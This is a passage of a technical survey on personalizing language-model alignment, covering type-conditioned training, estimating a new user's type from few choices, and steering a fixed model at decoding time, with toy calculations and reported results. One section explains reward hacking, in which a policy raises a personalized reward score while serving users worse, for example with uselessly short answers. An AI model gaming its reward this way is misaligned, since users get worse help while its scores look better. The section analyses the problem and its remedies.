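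The preference advantage is the reward minus a baseline, divided by the user's running spread. The baseline is the higher of the group's mean and the user's running mean minus a margin. Suppose a user has a running mean of 0.4 and a spread of 0.2, and the margin is one spread, so the baseline cannot fall below 0.2. In a group with a mean of 0.1, a response that earns 0.15 is above average but gets an advantage of −0.25, so the policy isn't rewarded for merely beating a poor group. Zhang and colleagues describe the rule as keeping the baseline from rising too far above the user's history, but taking the higher of two numbers can only keep it from falling too low. They report that their full framework beats other memory and reinforcement-learning methods on three sets of agent tasks. The framework also includes a new reward model and a memory of useful skills, so the gains can't be attributed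 to the calibration alone.

### One policy per type

When there are only a few types, developers can train a separate policy for each instead of conditioning one policy on the type, but nobody knows which users belong to which type. Chidambaram and colleagues' EM-DPO addresses this by alternating between sorting users into types and training the policies. As in ordinary DPO, the policy itself implies a score for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of π/π_ref.

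In the E-step (for "expectation"), the algorithm asks how well each policy's implied scores explain each user's choices. The probability that user i belongs to type k is

γ_ik = η_k · Π_j P_k(choice j) / Σ_l η_l · Π_j P_l(choice j),

where η_k is the current estimate of type k's share of the population and P_k(choice j) is the probability that policy k's scores assign to the user's j-th choice. Suppose the toy case has two policies whose implied scores are already those of A and B, and that both types are equally common. A user who picks S over D once is type A with probability 0.88. If the user does so twice, the probability rises to 0.98.

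In the M-step (maximization), the algorithm sets each type's share to the average of its γ's and trains each type's policy with DPO on all users' comparisons, weighting each comparison by its user's γ for that type. The comparison from the user who chose once counts 0.88 toward A's policy and 0.12 toward B's. In the next round, the algorithm uses the improved policies to sort the users more sharply.

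The policies can't all start out identical, because every user would then belong equally to every type and the policies would never diverge. Chidambaram and colleagues use K-means, a standard clustering method, to set the starting point, and warn that the outcome is sensitive to it.

EM-DPO was also tested on opinion polls from four countries, in addition to the personality data described earlier. Each of 1,500 simulated training users answered 32 questions according to their country's distribution of answers. The table shows how often the implied scores ordered held-out comparisons correctly.

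| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO policy for everyone | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One policy per country, true countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO helped in Britain and Pakistan and hurt in Indonesia and Mexico. A shared policy's neglect of minorities could explain the 2.9-point gain in Britain, the smallest group at 15 percent of users, but not the gain in Pakistan, the largest. Even perfect knowledge of each user's country changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction, so any method has little to gain from finding the types. EM-DPO's figures are also somewhat inflated, because the evaluation used the policy that performed best for each country on the test data, whereas a deployed system would have to choose one from the user's own answers.

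Separate policies share nothing during training, and some users get a worse policy because their reward is hard to optimize starting from the reference model. Suppose the reference model wrote detailed responses, which type B prefers most, only once in a thousand tries. A GRPO group of eight would include a detailed response less than 1 percent of the time, so type B's policy would rarely have one to learn from, even with an accurate reward. It could still learn to write mixed responses, which might lead it to produce detailed ones more often.

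CurriPO, a training method by Kim and Choi, uses such stepping stones. It saves a checkpoint after each round of training and tests all the checkpoints so far against every user's reward model. It then picks the worst-served user among those whom some checkpoint already serves tolerably, and trains for that user starting from the checkpoint their reward model rates highest. The KL penalty measures distance from that checkpoint instead of from the original policy, so the policy can move far from the original in small steps. At the end, each user gets the checkpoint that scores best on their reward.

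On the first running task, CurriPO reached an average satisfaction of 0.514, compared with 0.341 for ordinary per-user training, and cut the training time for 12 users from 2.6 hours to 1.1. Across all the tasks, it reached 1.2 to 2.1 times the satisfaction of the strongest baseline, with the largest gains for users whom ordinary training served badly. These results so far cover only simulated robots, with preferences over speed, energy use and height. Language models start with a much wider range of behavior, so fewer users may need a stepping stone.

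### Training against a written evaluation

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of personalized policy training on language. Its reward model is a language model that writes out its reasoning. It reads three of a user's past choices, describes the user's likely preferences for the current request, turns them into weighted criteria, and scores each response against those criteria. The type is therefore a text description that can change with the request, so the same user can be described as wanting concrete tips about music and nuance about moral philosophy.

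The 8-billion-parameter version ordered 72.7 percent of comparisons correctly on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, and 65.3 percent on PRISM, a survey-linked dataset of conversations about values. The best earlier methods at the same model size reached 69.8 and 63.3 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B on the Chatbot Arena data in two ways. The reward model scored the policy's own responses for GRPO and labeled which response in each pair was better for DPO. Every model in the comparison, trained or not, received the user's past preferences in its prompt. Three other language models rated how well the responses suited the user on a scale from 1 to 5.

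| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 2.95 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 3.16 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 3.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO with P-GenRM | 3.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO with P-GenRM | 3.35 |

The small trained models beat untrained models about nine times their size. All three judges rated the GRPO policy higher than the untrained 8B model, by 0.35 to 0.50 points, so the gain doesn't depend on one judge. The confidence intervals don't overlap, but they come from repeating the evaluation five times, so they measure how much the ratings fluctuate and leave out the variation between training runs or samples of users.

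The comparison doesn't include an 8B policy trained on the same data with an ordinary reward, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from personalization and how much from answers that are better for everybody. The test also has no human raters. It does show that a language model trained with a personalized reward based on a few past choices can produce responses that outside judges prefer.

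### When the policy exploits a personalized reward

*Reward hacking* means raising the learned score without serving the user better. Any reward model can be hacked, but personalized ones are more vulnerable because they have less data on each type and learn from whatever distinguishes one type's choices from another's. A policy can therefore raise its score by exaggerating those differences. For example, it might give uselessly short answers to a user who likes short ones, or use gardening metaphors in an answer about taxes because the user's profile mentions gardening.

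Adding a fourth response to the toy case shows the danger. Suppose the reference model gives a one-word answer 1 percent of the time and S, M and D 33 percent each. Type A finds one-word answers useless and would score them 0. The reward model's training data includes no judgments of one-word answers by A, but the model has learned that A likes brevity, so it scores them 3. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the optimized policy's share of one-word answers from 14 to 59 percent. The average learned score rises from 2.0 to 2.6, while A's true expected reward falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

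A stronger KL penalty limits the damage, but it also limits how far the policy can adapt to the user. Keeping task quality as a separate reward, as PARPO does, helps when the quality score penalizes the exaggeration. Combining two rewards also helped in Zhang and colleagues' ablation of P-GenRM. Reinforcement learning with only a reward for evaluations that covered the user's stated preferences raised accuracy on the Chatbot Arena data from 66.8 to 69.1 percent, and adding a reward for correct orderings raised it to 71.1 percent.

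Critique-and-edit training addresses the problem by using a generative reward model, which scores the response and also writes a critique of it, for example that the answer is short, as the user likes, but omits the one fact the user asked for. The policy revises its response using the critique and is then trained on both versions. In the toy case, the policy might revise a one-word answer into S, and so learn from S even if it would not have written S without the critique. Written critiques also make it easier for developers to notice when the reward model is rewarding the wrong things.

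The remedy can fail because the critic is also a learned model. If it predicts that A wants one-word answers, its critiques will favor them. Each training example also requires a critique and a second response, which adds a good deal of computation.

### When each design pays

Training a type-conditioned policy takes computation up front, so it is most worthwhile when there are many requests and the reward seldom changes. Suppose training generates eight responses to each of 100,000 prompts, or 800,000 in all. Best-of-16 steering generates 15 extra responses per request, so counting only generation, it exceeds that total after about 53,000 requests. A popular service would receive that many requests quickly, but a small pilot might never do so. The developers also have to retrain the policy each time they revise the reward.

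Separate policies suit a handful of distinct types with plenty of data for each. They avoid the risk that a single policy will ignore z, and developers can test each one on its own. But an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so ten full copies need 160 gigabytes. Adapters add only tens of megabytes per type and are usually a better choice than full copies. With hundreds of types, a single conditioned policy is more practical because it can apply what it learns from some users to similar ones.

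Before choosing either, developers should compare a policy trained on the averaged reward with separate policies trained for each of a few known types. In the opinion-poll experiment, knowing every user's true type improved results by less than 3 points. If the gap is that small, the added complexity brings little benefit, and a text description of the user in the prompt is an easier first step.

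## Estimating a new user's type

A type-conditioned policy and a steered model both need an estimate of z, and for a new user the system has to make it from a few of that user's choices.

### Bayes' rule on the toy case

If the possible types and their scores are already known, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each type from the user's choices, as in the E-step of EM-DPO. This posterior probability is proportional to the type's prior probability times the probability that a user of that type would make those choices.

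Type A chooses S over D with probability 0.88, and type B does so with probability 0.12. If the two types are equally likely at first, one choice of S over D raises the probability that the user is type A from 0.5 to 0.88. If the user then chooses D over S, that probability returns to 0.5, because each type would make this pair of choices with probability 0.88 × 0.12.

A system that includes only types A and B learns nothing from this pair of answers. Now suppose it also includes the in-between user from the first section, who scores S and D equally and likes M best, and gives all three types the same prior. The in-between user makes these two choices with probability 0.25, compared with 0.105 for A or B, so the posterior is 54 percent for the in-between type and 23 percent each for A and B. Contradictory answers can be informative, but only if the system includes a type likely to give them.

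The posterior also depends heavily on how noisy the system assumes people's choices are. The 0.88 comes from the 2-point gap between S and D. If the fitted scores were half as large, the same choice would raise the probability of type A to only 0.73, and if they were twice as large, to 0.98. Because the size of the scores reflects how consistently the training users chose, the estimate will be too confident for a new user who chooses less consistently than they did.

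Repeated questions can also make the system overconfident. The formula assumes every answer is an independent draw, but someone who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat the first answer. The system would then assign 98 percent probability to the type based on what is effectively one answer.

### Encoders that output a distribution

With a continuous z and a neural reward model, applying Bayes' rule exactly would require integrating over every possible z. The encoder in variational preference learning instead approximates the posterior with a normal distribution. It turns each of the user's comparisons into a vector and combines the vectors with an attention layer. During training, Poddar and colleagues paired each new comparison with four or eight different samples of the same user's other choices, so the encoder had to handle different sets of answers. For a new user, the encoder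 needs only one pass and no further training. But the method can undergo posterior collapse, and it estimates each user in isolation.

Variational Reward Factorization, from Lee and colleagues, combines an encoder with the weighted reward functions of the first section. Its encoder gives every comparison its own normal distribution, with mean m_i and variance s_i², and multiplies these distributions together. The product is again a normal distribution, with

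m = Σ(m_i / s_i²) / Σ(1 / s_i²) and s² = 1 / Σ(1 / s_i²).

The combined mean gives more weight to clearer comparisons, which have lower variance. Suppose type A lies at 1 and type B at −1 on a single dimension. If one comparison has mean 1 and variance 0.2, and another has mean −1 and variance 0.8, the combined mean is 0.6 and the combined variance is 0.16.

The combined variance is smaller than either original variance, even though the two comparisons point in opposite directions. The formula for s² has no term for disagreement, so every extra comparison narrows the estimate. Two equally clear but contrary answers would produce a confident estimate halfway between A and B, whereas Bayes' rule with two types would return to even odds. Lee and colleagues show that one PRISM user with varied tastes has a wider distribution than a more consistent user with the same number of comparisons. The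 extra width must come from the encoder assigning larger variances to that user's individual comparisons, because the formula doesn't account for conflicts between them.

The next step converts the distribution into weights. Each shared reward function φ_k has its own normal distribution, called a *basis*, with mean m_k and standard deviation s_k. The system measures the squared Wasserstein distance from the user to each basis,

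W_k² = (‖m − m_k‖² + ‖s − s_k‖²) / D,

where D is the number of dimensions, and sets each weight in proportion to exp(−W_k² / τ). The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest basis dominates. If the bases for A and B lie at 1 and −1 and have the same spread as the user at 0.6, the squared distances are 0.16 and 2.56. With τ at 1, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08.

The training users share these bases, so a new user with one or two answers can benefit from patterns in everyone's data. However, a wide distribution for the user doesn't necessarily produce even weights. If all the bases have the same spread, the user's spread adds the same amount to every distance and cancels out. If the bases have different spreads, greater uncertainty about the user shifts the weights toward the wider bases, regardless of what those bases represent.

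The last component is a *variance-attenuated loss*, which makes the reward model learn less from comparisons on which the bases disagree. Let Δ_k be the gap between two responses under φ_k. The method computes the weighted mean μ_Δ and weighted variance v_Δ of these gaps and replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with

σ(μ_Δ / √(1 + π v_Δ / 8)).

For S against D, the gaps on the two bases are 2 and −2. With weights of 0.92 and 0.08, the ordinary formula predicts that the user will pick S 84 percent of the time, and the attenuated one predicts 80 percent. If all the weight is on one basis, the variance is zero and the two formulas agree. Because the loss treats mixed weights as uncertainty, it also moves predictions toward 50 percent for a user whose tastes are mixed but well known.

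Lee and colleagues tested the method on *unseen* users, whose data was not used in training. PersonalLLM consists of simulated users, while TL;DR (comparisons of summaries) and PRISM contain the choices of real people. PAL, a rival method, scores a response by its distance from the user's ideal point. Bose and colleagues developed LoRe.

| Method | PersonalLLM, very diverse users | TL;DR, 150 comparisons per training user | PRISM |
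|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | 90.5% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.9% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| Variational Reward Factorization | 95.1% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

Variational Reward Factorization did best on all three datasets. It beat a single reward for everyone by 4.6 points on simulated users but by only 1.4 to 2.0 points on real ones. The other personalized methods often did worse than the single reward, so using a poor estimate of the user can be worse than using no estimate.

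Lee and colleagues varied the number of example comparisons on PRISM from one to nine. Their method was ahead throughout, and its lead over PAL was largest, at 1.9 points, with a single example. Their loss contributed more to accuracy than the product formula did. Replacing the formula with a plain average lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points, while going back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss lowered it by 1.8 to 3.6.

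A posterior is only useful if its probabilities are roughly right. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 points with a single reward to 2.7 with Variational Reward Factorization. On the larger TL;DR set, the gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points. Lee and colleagues compared calibration only with the single reward, so it isn't clear whether their method is better calibrated than other personalized ones.

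### Fitting a user's weights directly

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has no encoder. It fits a new user's weights z by logistic regression, maximizing

Σ_j log σ(z · Δφ_j) − (ρ/2)‖z‖².

Here Δφ_j lists the differences between the chosen and rejected responses in the user's j-th comparison. The problem has a single best solution, which a computer can find in about a tenth of a second.

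The penalty ρ acts as a prior. In the toy case, one choice of S over D with ρ at 1 gives weights of about 0.37 on A's scores and −0.37 on B's. With ρ at 0.1 the weights grow to 0.80 and −0.80, and with no penalty they would grow without bound. The estimate correctly ranks S above D, but it scores M at zero, halfway between them, although both types like M. A choice between S and D gives no information about what A and B have in common. LoRe would avoid this mistake because its weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they always score M at 1.5.

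Shenfeld and colleagues measured how often a language-model judge, playing the user, preferred the personalized response to the original model's. PReF won 77, 83 and 85 percent of the time after 5, 10 and 20 answers from the user. Variational preference learning won 78 percent after 5 answers and leveled off at 80, so PReF made better use of longer histories. Each simulated user had two simple traits, such as a liking for concise responses, and this setup suits PReF because it adds up a few reward functions.

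The test with real people had only 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of responses, the first 15 to fit the weights and the other 15 to test them. The 67 percent win rate over GPT-4o's default responses has a 95 percent confidence interval of 57 to 77 percent. The often-quoted figure of 10 answers comes from the simulations. The study also didn't compare the personalized responses with ones rewritten without personalization, so some of the gain may come from changes that most people would like.

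PReF did worse in Lee and colleagues' tests. On the very diverse PersonalLLM users, it scored 94.4 percent for users in the training data and 81.1 percent for new ones, the lowest of any trained method. PReF also needs training data in which several people judge the same pair of responses. PRISM lacks these shared pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues added judgments by language models, which means their PRISM results also partly reflect simulated users.

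### Reweighting an ensemble

The methods so far require training data that identifies which comparisons came from the same person. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) introduces HyRe, which doesn't require this information. HyRe trains a reward model with 100 output layers, or *heads*, on a shared network. Each head also adds the output of its own fixed random network, which keeps the heads from all learning the same function. The heads fit the training data about equally well but give different rewards in cases that the data don't determine.

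For a new user, HyRe counts how many of the user's choices each head gets wrong and gives head k a weight proportional to exp(−errors_k). If the toy case had one head for each type, a choice of S over D would give A's head a weight of 0.73. A second such choice would raise it to 0.88, while a contrary second choice would make the weights equal again. This is Bayes' rule with a fixed amount of noise, and every error counts the same regardless of the gap between the scores.

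Using the heads' probabilities, as the ordinary Bayes' rule does, worked worse in most tests than counting their errors. On a set of questions that a model should decline to answer, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6 to 71.3 percent with error counts but only to 62.3 percent with probabilities. The probability method puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident wrong prediction, so a single odd label can nearly rule out a good head.

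The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. The last column shows accuracy with the best weights, found using the test answers, so it is an upper limit.

| Reward model | Original | Equal weights | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

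With the smaller model, one example reduced performance, and five only recovered what was lost by splitting the model into heads. The examples came from datasets that each had their own standard for a good answer, and many of those standards concern safety or correct reasoning, so the results show adaptation to a task more than to a person.

HyRe can only produce preferences that some combination of its heads can represent. When Lee, Williams and colleagues adapted the ensemble to harmlessness data, accuracy rose from 50.9 to 57.7 percent, while a model retrained on such data reached 73.3 percent. Adding heads beyond about 50 helps little.

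### Choosing the questions

With all these methods, some questions reveal more about a user's type than others. The standard measure is *information gain*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about z. In the toy case with even odds, asking about S and D yields 0.47 bits of the 1 bit needed to settle the type. Asking about S and M yields only 0.15 bits, because both types like M, so their choices overlap more.

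Poddar and colleagues used this criterion with their encoder. They drew many candidate sets of questions from the existing data, computed the expected gain of each set, and asked the set with the highest. In simulated control tasks, policies reached the same performance with half as many queries. They suggest the technique could carry over to language models but didn't test it on them.

PReF instead looks for the pair of responses on which the plausible weights disagree most. It keeps a matrix of the directions that earlier questions have covered, finds the least-covered direction, and has a language model write two responses that differ along it. In the toy case, after a question about S and D, the least-covered direction is what A's and B's scores have in common, so the next question might compare M with a response that both types dislike. The answer would correct the mistaken score for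 M. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which has the narrower aim of finding the best response to one prompt. UserAlign generates 20 texts or 40 images and represents each by features from a pretrained model. It models the user's taste as unknown weights on those features. In each round, the user compares the current favorite with the response that could beat it by the largest margin under any weights not yet ruled out. UserAlign stops asking when that margin is small enough.

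The method is fast because it assumes that answers contain no noise. In the toy case, one choice of S over D would permanently rule out type B. A contrary second choice would rule out type A as well, and the algorithm would fall back on the single set of weights that best fits all the answers. With one set of weights, no other response can beat the favorite, so the normal stopping rule would end the questions even though the contradictory answers had made the user's preferences less clear. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption for short sessions in which people know what they want.

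UserAlign had by far the largest human test of the methods here, with 960 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some played an assigned persona and others followed their own tastes. The table shows how often the second group preferred the selected response to the model's default. The random-questions method fits a taste model to the answers in the same way but picks its pairs at random.

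| Task | Questions | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food advice | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

A response picked at random from the pool beat the default 42 to 44 percent of the time, so even random questions helped a great deal. With standard errors of 3 to 4 points, the advantage of choosing the questions over asking random ones is fairly clear for food after ten questions but unclear for images. The main drawback is that the user has to make new comparisons for every prompt. Making ten may be worthwhile when designing a logo, but few people would do so to choose a dinner.

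### Learning during use

A system can avoid a separate question session by learning while it answers real requests. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this without data from other users. For each request, the system writes two responses, the user picks one, and a small reward network retrains on all the picks so far. The retraining can run in the background.

The system builds both responses token by token, adding the learned reward to the language model's own probabilities. The first response uses the current reward as it stands. The second adds an exploration bonus to each candidate token v:

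bonus(v) = ων · ‖∇r(v) − ∇r(v₁)‖, measured relative to past comparisons.

Here ω is the weight on the reward, ν sets the amount of exploration, and v₁ is the token chosen for the first response. The gradient ∇r describes how the predicted reward changes with the network's parameters. The bonus is large when the two responses depend on parameters that earlier comparisons have done little to constrain, because choosing between them then provides new information.

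The bonus matters a lot early on. For a user who wanted concise answers, an independent reward model rated the responses 0.64 after 20 rounds with the bonus, compared with 0.51 when the system sampled the second response at random. The score was only 0.53 when the system favored tokens where the language model's predictions were uncertain, so uncertainty about the next word is evidently a poor guide to uncertainty about the user.

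With the bonus, the score rose from 0.39 for the unmodified model to 0.56 after 5 rounds, 0.63 after 10 and 0.66 by the end of training. Amulet, a method that uses a written description of the preference and needs no feedback, scored 0.67. For a preference as simple as brevity, asking the user works as well as dozens of comparisons. Feedback is more valuable for tastes that people can't easily describe. These are harder to test, because GPT-4o simulated the user in every experiment from a one-line instruction, such as to prefer creative answers. For each comparison, a real user would also have to wait about 23 seconds (in the tested setup) for two full responses, at least one of them partly experimental, and read both.

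Users often state their priorities without being asked, for example by requesting a "cheap and clean hotel." *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) treats such a request as a ranking, with price first and cleanliness second. In its model, many rankings from one user reveal the differences between that user's weights but not their overall level. Someone with weights of 1 on price and 0 on cleanliness puts price first 73 percent of the time, and so does someone with weights of 2 and 1. But if one hotel scores 0.9 for price and 0.1 for cleanliness, and another scores 0.7 for both, the first person prefers the first hotel and the second person prefers the other. Cao and colleagues prove that a system relying on rankings alone can keep choosing wrongly forever, and they solve this by also using users' satisfaction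 with the options they received.

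## Steering a fixed model toward the estimated type

Once a system has estimated a new user's type, it can use the type-conditioned reward to steer a single fixed model as it generates text. This avoids retraining and lets developers change the steering strength for each request.

The target is still the optimum from the first section, π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y, z)/β) / Z(x, z). Each method approximates it by working with less than the full set of responses, such as a few complete responses, the next token, or the model's internal state.

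### Best-of-N

Best-of-N samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. For a type-A user in the toy case with N = 2, it returns S if at least one sample is S, which has probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9. It returns D only if both samples are D, which has probability 1/9, and it returns M with the remaining probability of 3/9. The expected reward is 5/9 × 2 + 3/9 × 1.5 = 1.61, compared with 1.17 for a single sample. With N = 4 it rises to 1.88, slightly above the exact policy's expected reward at β = 0.5.

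Best-of-N has no β, and N sets the strength of the steering instead. For the same expected reward, best-of-4 diverges from the reference model only slightly more than the exact policy does, with a KL divergence of 0.56 compared with 0.55.

Compute grows in proportion to N while the gains shrink. Going from four samples to eight adds only 0.10 to type A's expected reward. The system can't return anything that the reference model didn't write. If the model wrote detailed responses once in a thousand tries, a type-B user would need about 700 samples for an even chance of getting one.

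Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much personalized output can improve by selecting among sampled responses. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a user's history or profile and sampled up to 64 responses per prompt on nine datasets, which included headlines, long answers and explanations of recommendations. They scored each response by ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, against a text the user had written. An oracle that picked the highest-scoring response kept improving up to 64 samples. Selecting with the best of four general-purpose reward models achieved at most 23 percent of that improvement, and less than 12 percent on eight of the nine datasets.

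The toy case shows why gains from a general reward level off. M scores highest under the pooled reward, so best-of-4 with that reward gives type A only 1.40, and more samples cannot raise it above 1.5. With type A's own reward, the limit is 2. But the oracle overstates the possible gain, because it selects using the known answer and because the highest of 64 overlap scores rises partly by chance, even when no response suits the user better.

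To close the gap, Ma and colleagues trained a *factorized ranking model*. A language model's last layer produces a *hidden state*, the list of numbers from which it computes the next token's probabilities. The ranker uses a network of only 1 to 30 million parameters to compute a score from the hidden states for the request, the user's profile and the response. The profile's hidden state serves as z, so the ranker needs no comparisons from the user. Ma and colleagues trained it on 64 sampled responses per prompt, each labeled with its overlap with the user's own text.

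The ranker beat all four general reward models on every dataset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned on the same data did better, but the 30-million-parameter ranker achieved 45 to 94 percent of that model's gain, depending on the dataset, and scored responses about ten thousand times faster. Its choices also scored higher on BLEU, a different overlap measure that agreed with ROUGE-L on the best response in only 12 to 37 percent of cases. Both measures score a response by its overlap with one particular text, but a user might be just as happy with a response in different words, and the study had no human raters.

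### Scoring unfinished text

Reward-guided decoding steers while the response is still being written. At each step it gives every candidate token v the score

log π_ref(v | x, y_<t) + λ · r(x, y_<t v, z),

where y_<t is the text so far and λ corresponds to 1/β. The system then picks the highest-scoring token or samples in proportion to the exponential of the score.

The reward model was trained on whole responses, but here it has to score partial ones. Suppose S and M open with the same summary, and the reference model then stops half the time (giving S) and adds detail the other half (giving M). Type B scores S at 0 and M at 1.5. How much is the summary worth to B before the ending is known?

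One answer is to score the fragment as if it were finished. Alignment as Reward-Guided Search (ARGS), a 2024 method, does this by appending the end-of-response token to each candidate. The summary then looks like S and scores 0. With λ at 2, type B's response opens with the summary 4 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent under the exact policy.

Controlled Decoding (2023) trains a second network to predict the average reward of the reference model's completions, which is 0.75 here. This raises the figure to 14 percent, which is still too low because the average is taken over unsteered completions, while the decoder will also favor M over S at the next step. The exact value to use instead of 0.75 is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β), or 1.18.

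Controlled Decoding, the better approximation, doesn't necessarily work better in practice. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) tested both methods with unpersonalized reward models. With Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, ARGS raised the average reward from 2.76 to 3.23 and Controlled Decoding raised it to 3.09. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ARGS raised it from −0.24 to 1.87, but Controlled Decoding brought no meaningful improvement, even with a different reward model or twice the training data. This is probably because its value network, which ARGS doesn't have, failed to generalize to new prompts.

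### Token-level values from a personalized reward

*PAD* (Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of reward-guided decoding to individual preferences. It uses the weighted reward from the first section, but with features for each token instead of each response. The expected future reward is then the user's weights times the expected sum of future features. Because the weights are outside the sum, a model that has learned the features can serve a new user as soon as it has that user's weights.

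To learn values for single tokens from comparisons of whole responses, PAD splits DPO's implied score for a response into one term per token:

β · Σ_t log(π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)),

where π_θ is the model in training. Training fits the whole sum to people's choices, and each term then serves as the value of one token. During generation, PAD takes the 10 likeliest tokens and picks the one with the highest sum of log-probability and weighted log-ratio. If the ratios were exact, type B's response would open with the summary the correct 28 percent of the time, so in principle this solves the problem of unfinished text. In practice, PAD has to assume that every user's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of the same learned features.

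Chen and colleagues trained the features first and then a layer that produces the weights from a written preference, so their z is a description rather than an estimate from choices. They tested three preferences (helpful, harmless and humorous) on Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the unsteered model's. When PAD followed one preference at a time, it won 84 percent of comparisons on one set of prompts and 80 percent on another. Stating the preference in the prompt won 78 and 75 percent. PAD also beat prompting on eight combinations of preferences absent from its training data, such as expert and creative.

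The reward scores look more impressive than the win rates. The average reward across the three preferences rose from 0.32 to 1.28, but humor accounts for 84 percent of that gain. With all three preferences applied at once, PAD's win rate fell to 78 percent on the first set and 69 percent on the second. MetaAligner, which uses another model to rewrite a finished response, had a higher win rate on the second set, at 72 percent.

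PAD also needs a second large model to supply the ratios, and later work has mostly tried to shrink or remove it. T-POP, which learns from a user's picks during use, replaces it with a small network. Ma and colleagues reuse their ranker. Whenever the generator is unsure of the next token, they compute the direction in which a change to the hidden state would most increase the ranker's score, and add the corresponding amounts to the tokens' scores. This requires generating only one response. The method was about as good as best-of-2 to best-of-4 for short texts and long answers, and between one sample and best-of-2 for recommendations. On news headlines it did worse than one ordinary sample. It therefore misses most of the gain from choosing among 64 responses.

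### Using the effect of the user's context

*CoSteer* (2026) needs no trained reward model. It is meant for users who want a large cloud model's help without sending it their personal data. A small model on the user's device predicts each next token twice, once with the user's profile and history and once without. The difference shows which tokens the personal context favors, and the device adds it to the large model's predictions:

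log π(v) = log π_large(v | query) + c · [log π_small(v | query, context) − log π_small(v | query)] + constant.

Suppose the large model is equally likely to produce S, M and D. The small model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 without personal context, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the context includes the user's preference for short answers. With c = 1, the combined probabilities are 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. The bracketed term acts as a type-conditioned reward, with the personal context as z.

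*CoSteer* treats each token as an online learning problem and repeats its update up to 20 times. The bracket stays the same, so the repetitions change only c, and a developer could calculate the final value of c once in advance.

The experiments covered eight datasets and five pairs of models. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of how personal the responses were on one dataset, Cogenesis, which supplies user profiles and past experiences.

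| Large and small model | Large, no context | Small, with context | CoSteer | Large, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 1.5B | 7.63 | 7.63 | 8.50 | 8.60 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B and 7B | 7.87 | 8.60 | 8.64 | 8.76 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 1B | 7.13 | 7.52 | 7.73 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3, 8B and 0.6B | 7.99 | 7.79 | 8.65 | 8.96 |
| Qwen3, 32B and 0.6B | 8.22 | 7.79 | 8.56 | 9.03 |

For every model pair, CoSteer beat both alternatives that keep the context private. In the second row, though, the 7B model with context did nearly as well alone, so the 32B model added almost nothing. With the Llama pair, the rating for overall quality fell from 7.69 to 7.29. When the task was to follow a stated preference, such as being creative or concise, steering with the 0.6B model didn't really improve the 32B model, while putting the preference in the 32B model's prompt helped a lot.

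The privacy is also incomplete. The raw profile stays on the device, but the cloud model receives every token of the personalized response. If the response mentions the user's illness, the provider can read about it.

### Steering the hidden state

Steering can also act on the hidden state. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a vector u_t to the last hidden state h_t at each position t, so that the next-token probabilities become softmax(W(h_t + u_t) + b), where W and b belong to the model's fixed output layer. To find the vectors for each prompt, the method, MISVO, repeatedly samples a batch of responses, scores them, and adjusts the vectors to make the better ones more likely. It then returns the best response it found.

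Large vectors can push the model into states it never normally reaches and ruin the text, so MISVO penalizes deviation. The penalty is half the variance of the changes that u_t makes to the tokens' scores, weighted by the reference probabilities. This is better than penalizing the length of u_t, because two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the output. Raising every token's score by 1 incurs no penalty, because the probabilities stay the same. Changing the scores of three equally likely tokens by +1, 0 and −1 gives a penalty of 0.33, and the true KL divergence is 0.27. For changes half as large, the figures are 0.083 and 0.078, so the penalty approximates the KL divergence well for small changes but only roughly for large ones.

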